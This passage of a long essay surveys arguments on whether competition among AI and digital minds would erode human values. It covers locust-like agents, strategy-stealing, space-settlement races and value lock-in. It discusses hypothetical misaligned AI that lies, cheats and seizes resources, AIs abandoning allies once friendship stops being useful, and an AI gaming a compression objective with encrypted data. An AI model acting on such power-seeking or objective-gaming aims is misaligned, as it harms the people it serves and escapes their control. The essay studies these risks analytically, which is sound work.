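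The displays that survived might also be worthless in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, competing chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth. Gang violence can also be a signal. Bostrom wonders whether future signals would be more like the song of a nightingale or the croak of a toad.

The point about audits is the most damaging of these, though it depends on minds letting outsiders inspect them and on everyone trusting the inspectors. A mind with secrets might prefer to demonstrate its abilities by giving a concert. Simple signals don't always replace extravagant ones, since people with excellent credit records still buy expensive watches. But signaling would preserve only play that impresses an audience, and only as much as is needed to impress it, so it would not protect the games that friends play in private for fun.

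### Useful cooperation and real affection

Love and friendship may have better prospects if Millidge is right that competition itself favoured them. Pets show affection too, and cooperation has evolved independently many times. Millidge explains play and curiosity in the same way. A learner that only repeats what has worked before will never find anything better, so animals evolved a drive to explore. He thinks even envy is useful, because it stops one member of a group from becoming powerful enough to ignore the others.

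In Millidge's account, ideals such as duty, charity and justice came later. Societies turned the innate drives into rules that children could learn, and each generation refined the rules and made them more abstract. He counts liberalism among the results. It let people who disagreed about important things work together, and in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries liberal societies outcompeted most others. He thinks a society of AI systems might arrive at similar values independently, because it would also have to encourage cooperation and deal with cheats.

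Critics who commented on Millidge's talk doubt that these would be the values people worry about losing. One accepts that machines might develop versions of trust, reputation, affection and play, but sees no good reason to be confident that they would extend these to humans, or to any machine capable of appreciating them. Companies already make agreements and protect their reputations, which is useful, but a world containing only companies would be dead.

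Another commenter distinguishes between caring about a friend and acting like one because it is useful. People easily change habits they adopted for their usefulness. A child who no longer needs lifts from its parents stops asking for them, and someone wearing high heels for the first time quickly learns a new way of walking. An AI whose friendliness was this kind of habit would turn on its allies soon after friendship stopped being useful. The commenter adds that an AI with enough strategic ability would not need to be curious either, because it could work out when exploring was worthwhile and do it on purpose.

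Humans form the deeper kind of friendship because evolution gave them drives to care about others that most people cannot switch off. Digital minds might start with the same drives if they were copies of human brains, or with similar ones if their designers built them in, but selection or editing could replace those drives with calculation. Millidge suggests that AI systems might be able to read one another's thoughts. That could favour real loyalty, since a partner could tell a mind that cares from one waiting for a chance to betray it. But he also suspects that perfect monitoring would make many human values unnecessary, because their purpose is to prevent cheating.

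The same commenter thinks the talk makes a more general mistake by treating something that beats one alternative as if it were the best option. In an old dispute the commenter cites, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI designed to get better at compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, replied that the AI could do much better by building devices that sent it encrypted strings of zeros and then revealed the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and then compress to almost nothing. Science improves compression more than idleness does, but it is nowhere near the best option. Similarly, friendship may beat constant fighting without being the most competitive arrangement for minds that can merge or copy themselves.

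A reply in the discussion, apparently Millidge's own, concedes that competition does not always produce goodness, but maintains that it can and that in human evolution it produced things we call good. Cooperation might be a common outcome but exclude humans, or take a form we would not call values. The reply's position is much easier to defend than the idea that competition reliably preserves what matters. It also means that we cannot learn from the human record how often competition among very different minds would turn out so well.

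### Diversity without value

Millidge also argues that Malthusian competition doesn't necessarily make everything the same. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean where conditions are much the same everywhere, yet there are a great many kinds. If competition always produced a single winner, one kind should have replaced all the others.

He gives several explanations. An organism has limited energy, so what it uses for defence it cannot use for growth, and no design can be the best at everything. Investing more in any one ability usually brings diminishing returns. A new species also creates openings for others that can live off it or alongside it. Finally, a very successful species tends to lose its advantage through what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it already is.

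This could change the earlier arithmetic, in which the rivals kept a constant lead d in growth. Let p be the rivals' share of all resources, and suppose that their lead shrinks as they spread, reaching zero when they hold some share p*. In the simplest version, d = b(p* − p), where b is a positive constant, and the share changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × b(p* − p)

The rivals' share, p, grows until it reaches p*. If p* is 80%, the valued type permanently keeps the other 20%.

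Whether rarity would help conscious minds depends on why it helps a species. A rare species may do well because parasites have specialised in a more common one, or because it lives on something that others ignore. Suppose that a conscious mind and an unconscious one do the same job in the same way, but the conscious one needs slightly more hardware. Parasites, customers and competitors would have no reason to treat them differently, so being rare would not help the conscious mind. Bostrom notes that, on ecological grounds, we would expect the less efficient of two kinds competing for the same niche to die out. He adds that intelligent agents, unlike plants, can form alliances, so some of the less efficient kind might end up on the winning side. Otherwise, to survive, conscious minds would need work that they did better because they were conscious.

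Diversity alone does not guarantee value. Millidge himself says that we cannot expect plankton to have values. Alexander's economy of tiny agents would be diverse too, since empty space, asteroids, stars and inhabited planets would each favour a different variety of "goo". Variety might still be worth something. Carlsmith suspects that much of what people dislike about a universe full of paperclips, the standard example of what an AI with a pointless goal might produce, is its repetitiveness. An ecosystem whose members kept changing and adapting would at least avoid that.

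### How bleak would the winners' world be?

Carlsmith applies this question to a world run by "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as they can. He has come to regret the label, partly because it treats such agents as pests before anyone has looked at them. It is also misleading, because real locusts are short-sighted and not very competitive. Cancer is a poor comparison too, since it kills its host and dies with it. Agents that won a long contest for the universe would have to build excellent spacecraft and solve new problems. Carlsmith therefore expects them to be superintelligent, to understand nature deeply and to keep learning. He told ForeCast that such a world would contain "godlike minds", though they might not be conscious.

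Carlsmith takes little comfort in the machinery itself, however intricate. Some people believe that beauty comes with good function, as it seems to in a gazelle, but he does not find missiles especially beautiful. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, though he thinks this link is less likely than the one between consciousness and intelligence. Cooperation would probably remain useful among equals, but people are often unkind to those too weak to offer anything in return. Whether each of these goods would last depends on how closely it is tied to power, because things that usually go together tend to separate when selection strongly favors only one of them.

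Carlsmith argues that even if there are moral truths that very intelligent minds could discover, selection might favour minds that miss or ignore them. He compares morality to mathematics. Selection favours minds that get mathematics right because correct mathematics makes for better science and so for more power. But if being wrong about one branch of mathematics made a mind more powerful, strong enough selection would produce minds that had a blind spot there, or that knew the truth and ignored it. Morality could be like that branch. A winner that had seized every star might then have time to reflect on what is good, but only if selection had left it with some wish to do so and competition had not continued among its own parts.

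Carlsmith suggests that a locust world might leave us with mixed feelings, as nature does now. He thinks it could also be far worse, and that the chance of this is high enough to rule out leaving competition unrestrained.

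## Can good agents win by copying the methods of ruthless ones?

Locusts could take over only if minds with other values failed to keep up with them. Those minds might keep up by gaining power in the same way as ruthless agents and then using it differently. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) as a premise for other arguments. He supposes that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent strategy that captures about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for.

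The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then always win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

Christiano begins with an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose AI systems with bad aims control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Suppose also that the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems. There are then 100 equal competitors whose shares must add up to 100%, so by symmetry each can expect 1%, and humans together can expect to keep 99%. The argument only works if the total is fixed, so that nobody can shrink it by fighting,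 and the competitors are equally effective.

In his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both gather resources, and both fight the same wars or sign the same treaties. An observer could not tell them apart until the end, when one turns its resources into happy minds and the other into paperclips.

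An agent with good values, such as a utilitarian, can keep pace with a ruthless rival only if it delays spending on what it values. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth, which grows by 3% a year if they reinvest everything. If one spends a tenth of its income on art, its wealth grows by only 2.7% a year, and after 1,000 years it owns about a twentieth of what the other owns. If it had also reinvested everything, it would own as much as its rival and could start buying art then.

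Humans could have AI systems compete for them. Carlsmith separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work, but the parents' love directs it and the children benefit. He expects human labour to be hopelessly uncompetitive once machines can do everything, but AI systems working for people with good values might still be competitive. Getting AI systems to serve those values may take extra time or computing power, which researchers call an alignment tax. Carlsmith asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if that tax were zero.

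The assumption is clearly false for some goals. A member of Carlsmith's audience imagined an agent that cares only about solving one extremely hard mathematical puzzle, and whose best strategy would be unlike anyone else's. Carlsmith agreed that the assumption cannot hold for every value system, and said that people should start with their own values and look for particular disadvantages those values might bring.

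In comments on the essay, Wei Dai suggested that "assumption" was a misleading word for what was really a proposal that people should work to make the assumption true. He thought this was a good plan only if flexible influence would bring people most of what they really want and the assumption is not too hard to make true. Otherwise, it might be better to get far enough ahead to stop dangerous AI from arising, or to persuade governments to stop it together. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise for arguments, but agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

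### Contests that a truce could end

Competition can also harm good agents who copy their rivals perfectly. Suppose two powers have 100 units of resources each, and each spends 40 on weapons because the other does. If both cut their spending to 10, neither would gain an advantage, and each would have 90 units left instead of 60. Carlsmith calls such contests negative-sum, meaning that every participant ends up worse off than under some available alternative. In Taylor's argument, the arms race would shrink the total but leave the shares equal.

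A truce needs promises that each side can trust, and those are hard to arrange. But nobody in such a contest wants the waste, and Carlsmith hopes better technology will make these promises easier to keep. He is optimistic about avoiding many negative-sum contests. He thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch does not separate them clearly enough from a harder problem, in which good values lose even though nobody is trapped in a wasteful contest.

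Locusts are his main example of the harder problem. A power that loves weapons for their own sake wants to spend the 40 units on them, so cutting them to 10 would leave it worse off by its own standards. It has no reason to sign a truce, and the good power must keep spending or fall behind. A paperclip maximizer would gladly agree not to burn up galaxies in a race to reach new ones, because it wants the galaxies for paperclips, but a locust has no reason to agree because it enjoys the burning.

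People often see virtue in refusing to join a destructive race, and Carlsmith agrees when rivals might follow the example. But he compares cooperating with locusts to cooperating with a leopard, which would not reciprocate. Some bargaining is still possible. A locust might accept a border if war would slow its growth, but only until it expected to gain by attacking.

Locusts can arise without anyone designing them. Most agents want money or power for what it can buy, but an agent that comes to want power for its own sake may gain a small edge, because it never has to stop to spend it. Carlsmith sees this as a steady pressure, so partial locusts could appear long before complete ones. Restraining such agents would put freedom at risk, and he finds that frightening.

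### Methods that good agents cannot copy

Carlsmith lists several less extreme ways in which strategy stealing could fail, the most familiar of which involves moral rules. A paperclip maximizer will lie, cheat and steal when doing so helps it, and a good agent may refuse. How much this matters depends on how often cheating works, and it may rarely work among equals who remember who cheated them. Bad agents could have rules that hold them back too. For example, a cruel regime might forbid useful research for religious reasons. But good values seem especially likely to include rules that put an agent at a disadvantage.

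Some winning strategies may be terrible in themselves. If anxious workers turned out to be the most productive, as Bostrom feared they might, an agent that cared about suffering could copy the method only by causing the suffering it wanted to prevent. The same would be true of exploitation or tyranny. This handicap falls mainly on good agents, because a paperclip maximizer would object to a method only if it reduced the number of paperclips. Carlsmith considers the success of liberal societies over the past century very little evidence about all possible political systems, though some people take comfort in it.

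Good agents may also have fragile dependants. A civilization that protects biological humans has to supply them with air and food, and enemies can threaten them with plagues that would not affect software. Anyone who must protect something vulnerable has this weakness, including an AI that serves a dictator and must keep him alive.

An agent that doesn't care what its descendants want would have an advantage over almost every other agent. Any agent with a definite aim has to use resources to check that its copies and successors share that aim, and an indifferent agent can skip those checks. A paperclip maximizer would be at the same disadvantage as a utilitarian.

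Persuasion could favour either side, because some values may be easier to spread than others. Good agents would lose ground if their rivals' values were more appealing, but kindness is presumably more appealing than a goal like making as many paperclips as possible.

Carelessness, the last case on the list, can help an agent win even when it makes mistakes by its own standards. An agent that never asks whether its strategy causes suffering saves the time it would take to find out, though the answer might horrify it. Any agent that stops to think is at a disadvantage here, whatever its values. The disadvantage may be larger for good agents, since working out what is good takes a lot of reflection.

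Christiano worries that people might make a similar mistake by handing their resources to a badly aligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He thinks this would be worse than dropping out of the competition, because it strengthens the other side.

Wei Dai argued that human error is a more basic problem. An AI that defers to its owner will go along with the owner's mistakes, so it will do worse than a rival that makes its own long-term plans. The owner may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that the owner need only want something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The AI would know as much as its rivals about which resources were worth having.

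Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano's earlier proposals had described AI systems that serve much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. Dai suspected that Christiano was using the narrow version to argue that the AI would be safe and the broad version to argue that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were only steps in training a more capable one. The disagreement matters because a good agent can match a ruthless AI's strategy only by trusting its own AI with decisions that the agent cannot check.

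When questioned, Carlsmith admitted that his list was "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose any possible rival that had the right advantage. A rival with its own moral rules or its own fragile humans would have no advantage on those points. The agents that actually compete may not include the most dangerous kinds, which he sees as a reason for hope.

Another member of the audience suggested that competition would reward goodness, as markets do when firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to preferences in proportion to the money behind them. If one unconscious agent wanted paperclips and another wanted staples, they could make excellent trades and build ever more factories without producing anything we would think worthwhile.

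### How much could unrestrained locusts cost?

A comment on Carlsmith's talk describes two more ways strategy stealing could fail, which the commenter thinks could destroy about as much value as locusts. The first is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a region of space collapses into a lower-energy state and this change spreads at close to the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. If agents could trigger it, somebody with very few resources could destroy everything unless there was policing everywhere. The second is a race to launch space probes. The race would penalise agents who wanted to think before launching, and settlers might spread too widely for anyone to put protections in place.

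Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that space will favour defenders, so letting locusts compete without restraint would lose roughly 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter argues that distances in space are huge and reaching a target quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrives first could protect a region with a small fraction of the region's resources, unless an attacker sent far more. The commenter accepts that serious precautions would be necessary if this turned out to be wrong, or while nobody was sure.

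The estimate is easy to take apart. Let p be the chance that space favours defenders, x the share of value lost to locusts in that case, and y the share lost otherwise. The expected loss is

p × x + (1 − p) × y

The figure of 20% comes from setting p to 0.8, x to 0 and y to 1. But locusts could still reach some places first, and if they took a tenth of everything in a universe that favoured defenders, the expected loss would rise to 28%. If instead they took nothing in that universe and only half of everything in one that favoured attackers, the expected loss would fall to 10%. All these inputs are guesses, including the 80%.

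The 80% may be too high, because the most efficient large structures in space might be too slow to dodge an attack, and defenders would then have to give up efficiency to protect themselves. Vacuum decay is a separate danger. An attacker who triggered it would capture nothing, but one reckless agent could still destroy territory that was otherwise easy to hold. The commenter who gave the 80% figure put the chance that agents could cause vacuum decay at around 40%, relying on reports from better-informed people.

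### Can patience stop competition from changing values?

If every agent could copy the best strategy and postpone its own spending, no value system would have a lasting advantage. Luck would still shift resources between agents, but competition would stop changing which values are common. Whatever mixture of aims existed at that point would shape the rest of the future.

The case against decoupling starts from the familiar point that hard-working agents get richer than pleasure-seekers. The reply is that a clever enough pleasure-seeker will work as hard as anyone and enjoy itself later. But if it works for a thousand years, it has to ensure that the mind that finally stops working still wants to enjoy itself, and that every copy and successor made along the way does too. An agent that is happy for any successor to have power does not have to ensure this.

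A simple model shows what patience can do and where it falls short. Let c be the share of its income that an agent would like to spend on things it enjoys, k the fraction of that spending it manages to postpone, and m the share of income it uses to keep its successors loyal. If an agent that reinvests everything grows at rate r, this one grows at

r × (1 − c(1 − k) − m)

A locust doesn't want to spend (c = 0) and spends nothing on loyalty (m = 0), so it grows at the full rate r. An agent that does want to spend can close most of the gap by becoming perfectly patient (k = 1), however large its c is. Ruthless values and strategic skill are therefore partial substitutes, and selection can favour either one. The substitution is only partial because the patient agent still has to spend m on loyalty.

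Even a small m could matter eventually. If loyalty costs 1% of income, the patient agents' disadvantage is ten times the 0.1% assumed earlier for conscious minds, so their share would fall to half in a tenth of the time.

Digital minds might be able to keep m very low. A designer might store an AI's goals in a separate component and leave it unchanged while improving everything else, and minds that can inspect one another should be better than humans at spotting disloyalty. But today's AI systems have no such component, and a greatly altered mind might interpret the same stored goal differently. Software can also change itself far more than a human can, which gives it more ways to go wrong.

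The strictest societies have not become the most powerful ones, and some countries gained enormous influence through colonies that later broke away. But history is not much help here, because no past society could copy a loyal citizen exactly. Whether digital minds could stay loyal over very long periods depends on how reliably they could copy and check themselves.

Complete indifference to successors is probably not the best strategy either, because agents that make successors like themselves will, other things being equal, have more descendants like themselves. The winning amount of loyalty might therefore lie in between, in which case values would keep changing and competition would keep acting on them. This would be bad for any plan in which AI systems compete ruthlessly for thousands of years and then use their winnings for their original goal, whether that goal is to benefit humanity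 or to make paperclips.

Part of this dispute comes from two meanings of "values". The values of a traditional culture or an animal are largely the habits by which it lives and reproduces, so copying a rival's methods means giving some of them up. A paperclip maximizer's values are a goal separate from how it survives, so it can change all its methods and still want paperclips. Strategy stealing makes most sense for values of the second kind. Human values are a mixture of the two, since someone who loves their family cannot postpone all affection for a thousand years and still have the same relationships.

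The first AI systems to compete may be shortsighted and inconsistent, much as people are. Selection would then act strongly on their values, because few of them could plan ahead well enough to make up for values that put them at a disadvantage. Once patient planners were common, selection might act mostly on strategic skill. A small concern for humans would then be more likely to last if patient planners arrived within fewer generations. This is a guess about minds that don't exist yet, but it suggests that much of the erosion of values could happen early.

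Christiano treats a lack of patience as a one-time loss. People who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it, but those who do care can still compete on equal terms. Dai thought this was too glib, because people might wish, after more reflection, that they had cared about the long term all along, and by then they could have lost much of the universe's potential value even from a one-time loss.

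## Would a race to settle space reward burning resources?

A race to settle other stars would severely test patient agents, because unclaimed territory goes to whoever reaches it first. An agent that stopped to enjoy what it had gained might later find every place taken. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) uses economic theory to work out what kind of colonist would be left at the front of the race.

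### Why only the fastest remain

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered "oases", such as stars. A colony begins when a "seed", a craft that can build everything else from local materials, lands at an empty oasis. The colony grows and launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that nobody can enforce property rights in an oasis that no one has reached, so the first seed to land keeps it. He also assumes that colonists differ in what they want, that each colony decides for itself, that the race has gone on for a very long time, and that technology has stopped improving.

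Each colony chooses how long to grow before launching, how far and how fast to send its seeds, and how much to spend on "hardness", meaning protection against dust and cosmic rays. Let s be the time a colony spends growing, x the distance its seeds fly and v their speed. One generation then takes s + x/v. If the colony has gathered resources R(s), each seed costs C, and one seed in A survives the trip, the average number of new colonies it founds is

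G = R(s) / (C × A)

Suppose colonists at the front have G above 1, so their numbers grow. Some of them could launch slightly earlier, or send their seeds slightly farther, and still leave enough descendants to keep going. Those descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until G equals 1 and the front moves at the highest speed any strategy can sustain. On average, only one seed from each colony then survives to found another, however many the colony launches. Colonists who would rather stay and build something drop out of the leading group even if nobody defeats them.

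The model makes some odd predictions, including that hardness becomes extremely valuable. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a trip, halving the risk at every point along the way lets one in a million survive, so colonists would spend up to a million times the resources on each tougher seed. The model also predicts that colonists will not leave home in earnest until growth there begins to slow, and that those who fall behind will hurry to catch up and have little interest in lasting civilizations.

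Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use whatever supports fast growth and ignore the rest, so a region could still contain vast unused resources after the front has passed. He suggests that a wave of alien colonists might have come through our part of the galaxy and left it looking empty. "Burning the commons" therefore need not use up most of the resources, and Hanson does not estimate what share would be lost.

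Slower colonists might also come through later and use what the first wave ignored. If they started from the same place and moved at 79% of the first wave's speed, they would cover about half its volume, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49. Hanson thought neglecting such later waves was perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

### Those who stop racing

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter about life in a million years, Hanson describes the colonization front as a place with few luxuries, where life is as hard as it is for most wild animals. He thinks colonists there could still find nobility and happiness. Many would fall behind through bad luck, take ever riskier gambles to catch up, and mostly fail.

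The chapter adds that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it sometimes leaves a tiny fraction of its resources, at colonies far behind the front, to people who have given up the race. These people could develop their own oasis and send seeds to deserted oases nearby, and the region would become "lively and full". Hanson assumes that settled colonies can repel invaders, so the first colonists to stay would keep the place.

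Selection works only weakly against leaving a few people behind, so Hanson thinks that what those people do afterwards could be fairly arbitrary. Most of settled space could therefore end up with values that the race had hardly selected for or against. This gives art and friendship a better chance than the wildfire comparison suggests, but only if those values lasted among the racers until someone who held them stayed behind.

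Hanson puts at least a 5% chance on his assumptions applying well to at least 5% of our descendants. He considers this good for a forecast about the distant future, and the estimate leaves plenty of room for space to be settled in other ways.

### Patient settlers

One reply to Hanson is an early case of strategy stealing. In it, two civilizations start near each other at the same time. One wants to fill star systems with good lives, while the other consists of locusts. The first can race as hard as the locusts until its probes reach the farthest galaxies they can, and only then start creating good lives.

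Any self-copying probe must carry an AI, star maps and a huge library of technical knowledge. Adding instructions to create good lives later might increase the stored data by a billionth. Since data would be a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. After the locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the civilization whose probes carried the instructions would be 0.01 light-years behind, or less than four light-days. Chance differences in the spacing of stars would affect the race far more.

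The trillionth is an illustration, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. A 1% speed penalty would leave the patient civilization 100 million light-years behind over the same distance. But a settler would need a lot of extra cargo to lose that much speed. If a probe travelling at 90% of light speed were 1% heavier but launched with the same energy, it would be about 0.13% slower. At 99% of light speed the loss would be about 0.02%, because near light speed even large changes in energy per kilogram have little effect on speed.

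Small penalties do not have time to build up in a race to settle space, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Probes can only ever get to galaxies within some billions of light-years. In an endless race, any penalty would eventually be decisive. A civilization slower by a trillionth would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years.

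In a comment, Hanson largely accepted this argument. He agreed that patient colonists who control a large fraction of the early frontier can control a large fraction of the resources that remain unburned at the end. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis only once it was too far behind the front to help them compete. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that a designer can program self-control into a probe, which is easier than finding a human that patient.

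The concession covers who gets the leftover resources, not how much would be left, and it assumes that the probes keep their original goals. Suppose that one landing in a million corrupts a colony's goals. The chance of corruption is then about one in 500,000 after two successive landings and about 63% after a million. Any corrupted line that moved faster would take over the leading edge of settlement.

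The number of generations therefore matters a great deal. Hanson's chapter assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, so his colonists make many short hops. Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) contrasts this with a plan he helped develop in *Eternity in six hours*. That plan would use a small part of one solar system to send self-copying probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then send more probes to the stars around it. With so few generations, selection would have little opportunity to act.

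Another objection is that the probes themselves might suffer. A capable probe might register something like alarm when its energy ran low, and if most probes fail, the race could involve an enormous number of frightened deaths. But probes would consist mostly of shielding and fuel, with little room for computing, and would spend most of the trip on standby. The happy lives at the destination could then far outweigh any suffering on the way, even if it was intense. This argument fails if few of the settlers ever create good lives.

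### What extra fuel buys

How much the race rewards burning resources depends on how much a settler gains by spending extra energy on speed. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) gives a rough rule that the volume a probe can reach grows with the cube of its speed. A probe could reach a thousandth of the theoretical maximum at a tenth of light speed, 72% at 90% of light speed, and 97% at 99%.

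Raising a probe's speed from 90% to 99% of light speed takes almost five times as much energy per kilogram and increases the reachable volume by about a third. Reaching 99.9% takes about 3.5 times the energy needed for 99% and adds less than 3% to the volume. Faster probes also need more protection. Sandberg calculates that at 94% of light speed, ordinary interstellar gas would deliver about 150 kilowatts to each square metre of a probe's front.

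A civilization that could collect most of the Sun's energy would need only a small share of it to send probes at 90% of light speed. According to *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, trillions of launches would take about 0.1% of the Sun's output over a few thousand years. That would be enough to send hundreds of probes to each galaxy, to make up for the many that would be lost on the way. Sandberg also concludes that traveling fast would use only a very small part of the resources that settlers could reach.

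The cube rule overestimates the volume that slower probes can reach if they coast all the way, because cosmic expansion slows them down. In Sandberg's figures, a probe launched once at half the speed of light can travel about 4 billion light-years. If it stops every billion years to gather resources and accelerate again, it gets 86% farther and can reach more than six times the volume. Stops help much less at speeds very close to that of light. A race between moderately fast probes would therefore restore some of the repeated generations that Hanson's argument depends on.

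Settlers who could not go any faster might still send more probes. Sandberg compares these to lottery tickets, and a simple model shows how wasteful buying them could be. Suppose that n rivals each own an equal part of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. Each wins a share of it equal to its share of all the resources spent on the race. A rival keeps spending until one more unit of resources wins back only one unit, which happens when it has spent

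(n − 1) / n²

of a galaxy. Two rivals would each spend a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what they own. Ten rivals would each spend 90% of what they own. Together they would burn nine-tenths of the first galaxy to divide up the second, and each would end up with 0.11 of a galaxy when a truce would have left it with 0.2.

It is unclear whether extra launches would keep winning territory at that rate, since they might make little difference once both sides were almost certain to land a probe. One commenter used to think Hanson was probably right, but after looking into the question gives a roughly 30% chance that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of the galaxy's resources. Rivals might also agree to a truce, unless some of them were locusts.

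Sandberg finds that if two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins everything, because it can match every probe with a faster one. This advantage ends when both groups' probes reach the speed limit set by dust and radiation. Before then, the poorer group can win by surprise or by gathering resources first. In his example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources goes straight for a target 200 light-years away and takes 240 years. Its poorer rival, which would need 361 years to go directly, settles nearby systems first, uses their resources for a faster launch, and arrives after 214 years.

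Values would therefore matter less to the outcome than wealth and strategy at the start. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that a small head start in building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could give one side about five times its rival's energy after some 36 years. The advantage grows because the first collectors power the mining for the next. A commenter objects that growth on Earth might already have decided the contest by then.

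### Holding what they reach

Patient settlers gain nothing from keeping up if somebody can rob them when they stop. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, since the invader must bring everything across space. He is less sure about long-distance weapons, which might destroy an oasis with few resources but without capturing it. Sandberg relies on the threat that a defender able to convert matter into energy could use up its own resources before an invader took them, leaving the invader with a loss. This would not deter an attacker who wanted something other than resources.

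Recent work on war between galaxies also suggests that defenders have the advantage. Lasers arrive without warning, but the attacker has to aim using very old information. A beam fired from Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, would reach our galaxy 5 million years after the light used to aim it had left, so it would miss anything that moved unpredictably. Heavy projectiles could steer towards a target, but a defender could push them off course using far less energy than it took to launch them. An invasion fleet would have to brake in full view and then fight without supplies.

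This assumes a mature civilization spread among moving habitats. A colony that had just landed would lack that protection, and attacks between stars would give less warning than attacks between galaxies because the distances are much shorter. A defender who saw a projectile launched from Andromeda at 90% of light speed would have nearly 280,000 years to prepare. From a star ten light-years away, the warning would be about 13 months, or about 37 days at 99% of light speed. A much richer attacker might also send more weapons than the defender could stop. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* argues that spreading through the universe could raise the chance of humanity's annihilation.

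Fear of theft could do great damage even if nobody attacked, because settlers who felt insecure would have reason to use all their resources at once. Energy may be worth far more later, when the universe is colder and the same amount supports more computation. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. The reply to Hanson grants that the need for defence might upset plans to extract energy over trillions of years, but argues that settlers could still use it quickly to run computers. By the estimate Sandberg cites, using it quickly would preserve almost none of the potential value.

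Sandberg therefore wants ground rules in place before settlers are too far apart to enforce them. According to Hanson's chapter, later and richer expeditions can overrun anyone who leaves early to escape the rules, but only while the home system is still growing or inventing quickly. Once growth slows, those who left fast enough are beyond reach. Settlers would lose little by waiting as long as technology was improving. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. The weaker side would be the most tempted to break such an agreement, because it would lose an open race and its best chance would be to launch early and in secret.

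## Can digital minds keep their values fixed for millions of years?

An agreement about how to settle space is useful only if the minds that made it still want to keep it millions of years later. Patient agents, who compete now to enjoy the results later, need their values to last just as long. *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that digital minds could keep their values fixed for that long. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Lock-in means that some feature of a civilization will very probably persist for a very long time.

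Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by AI could keep its aims fixed. It could preserve an exact record of those aims, even very subtle ones, and carry them out through AI systems that shared them. If it already dominated the world, it could also prevent anyone else from disrupting it. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and say much less about whether anybody would build one. They think the arguments about records and disruption are solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would carry out the aims faithfully, because they cannot rule out every way an AI's values might drift.

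### Majority voting

A written text preserves only a little of what its writers thought. Nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about dilemmas that new technology has created. A digital institution could instead store whole minds, and later generations could ask them new questions. These minds might be emulations of the institution's founders, or AI systems that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders.

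A stored mind is a long string of bits, and hardware sometimes flips a bit by accident. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a chance p of flipping before the next check. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two have flipped, and the chance of that is

3p² − 2p³

If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five copies it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with seven about once in 3 million. Each extra pair of copies adds the same amount of storage but makes errors many times rarer.

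The copies also need regular repair. Suppose about 1.5 bits in every 100 billion flip each day, a plausible rate for ordinary computer memory. Over a billion years a typical bit would flip five or six times, so a vote among unrepaired copies would be no better than a coin toss. If the copies vote every day and the majority overwrites the minority, errors have little time to build up. After a billion years of daily votes, three copies would still leave about two million wrong bits in a petabyte (a million gigabytes), while five copies would give a 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte was correct.

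The same method works for computation. Several machines can perform each step, and the next step uses the most common answer. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even enormous computations remain practical.

An earthquake could destroy all the copies in one building, so the institution would need distant sites too. Suppose each of five sites has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day, and replacing the data takes a day. The chance that at least one good copy exists at all times over a billion years is then about 99.96%. Five copies at each of five sites means storing everything 25 times. Doing this for all data would be a severe handicap in a competitive economy, but doing it only for the minds of a few decision-makers would be a small one.

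All these figures hold only if the copies fail independently. If there is a 0.1% chance that something corrupts every copy in the same way, the error rate cannot fall below 0.1%, however many copies there are. Keeping the copies far apart protects against most physical accidents, but it is harder to see what would stop five identical minds from being persuaded by the same bad argument.

### What ended earlier regimes

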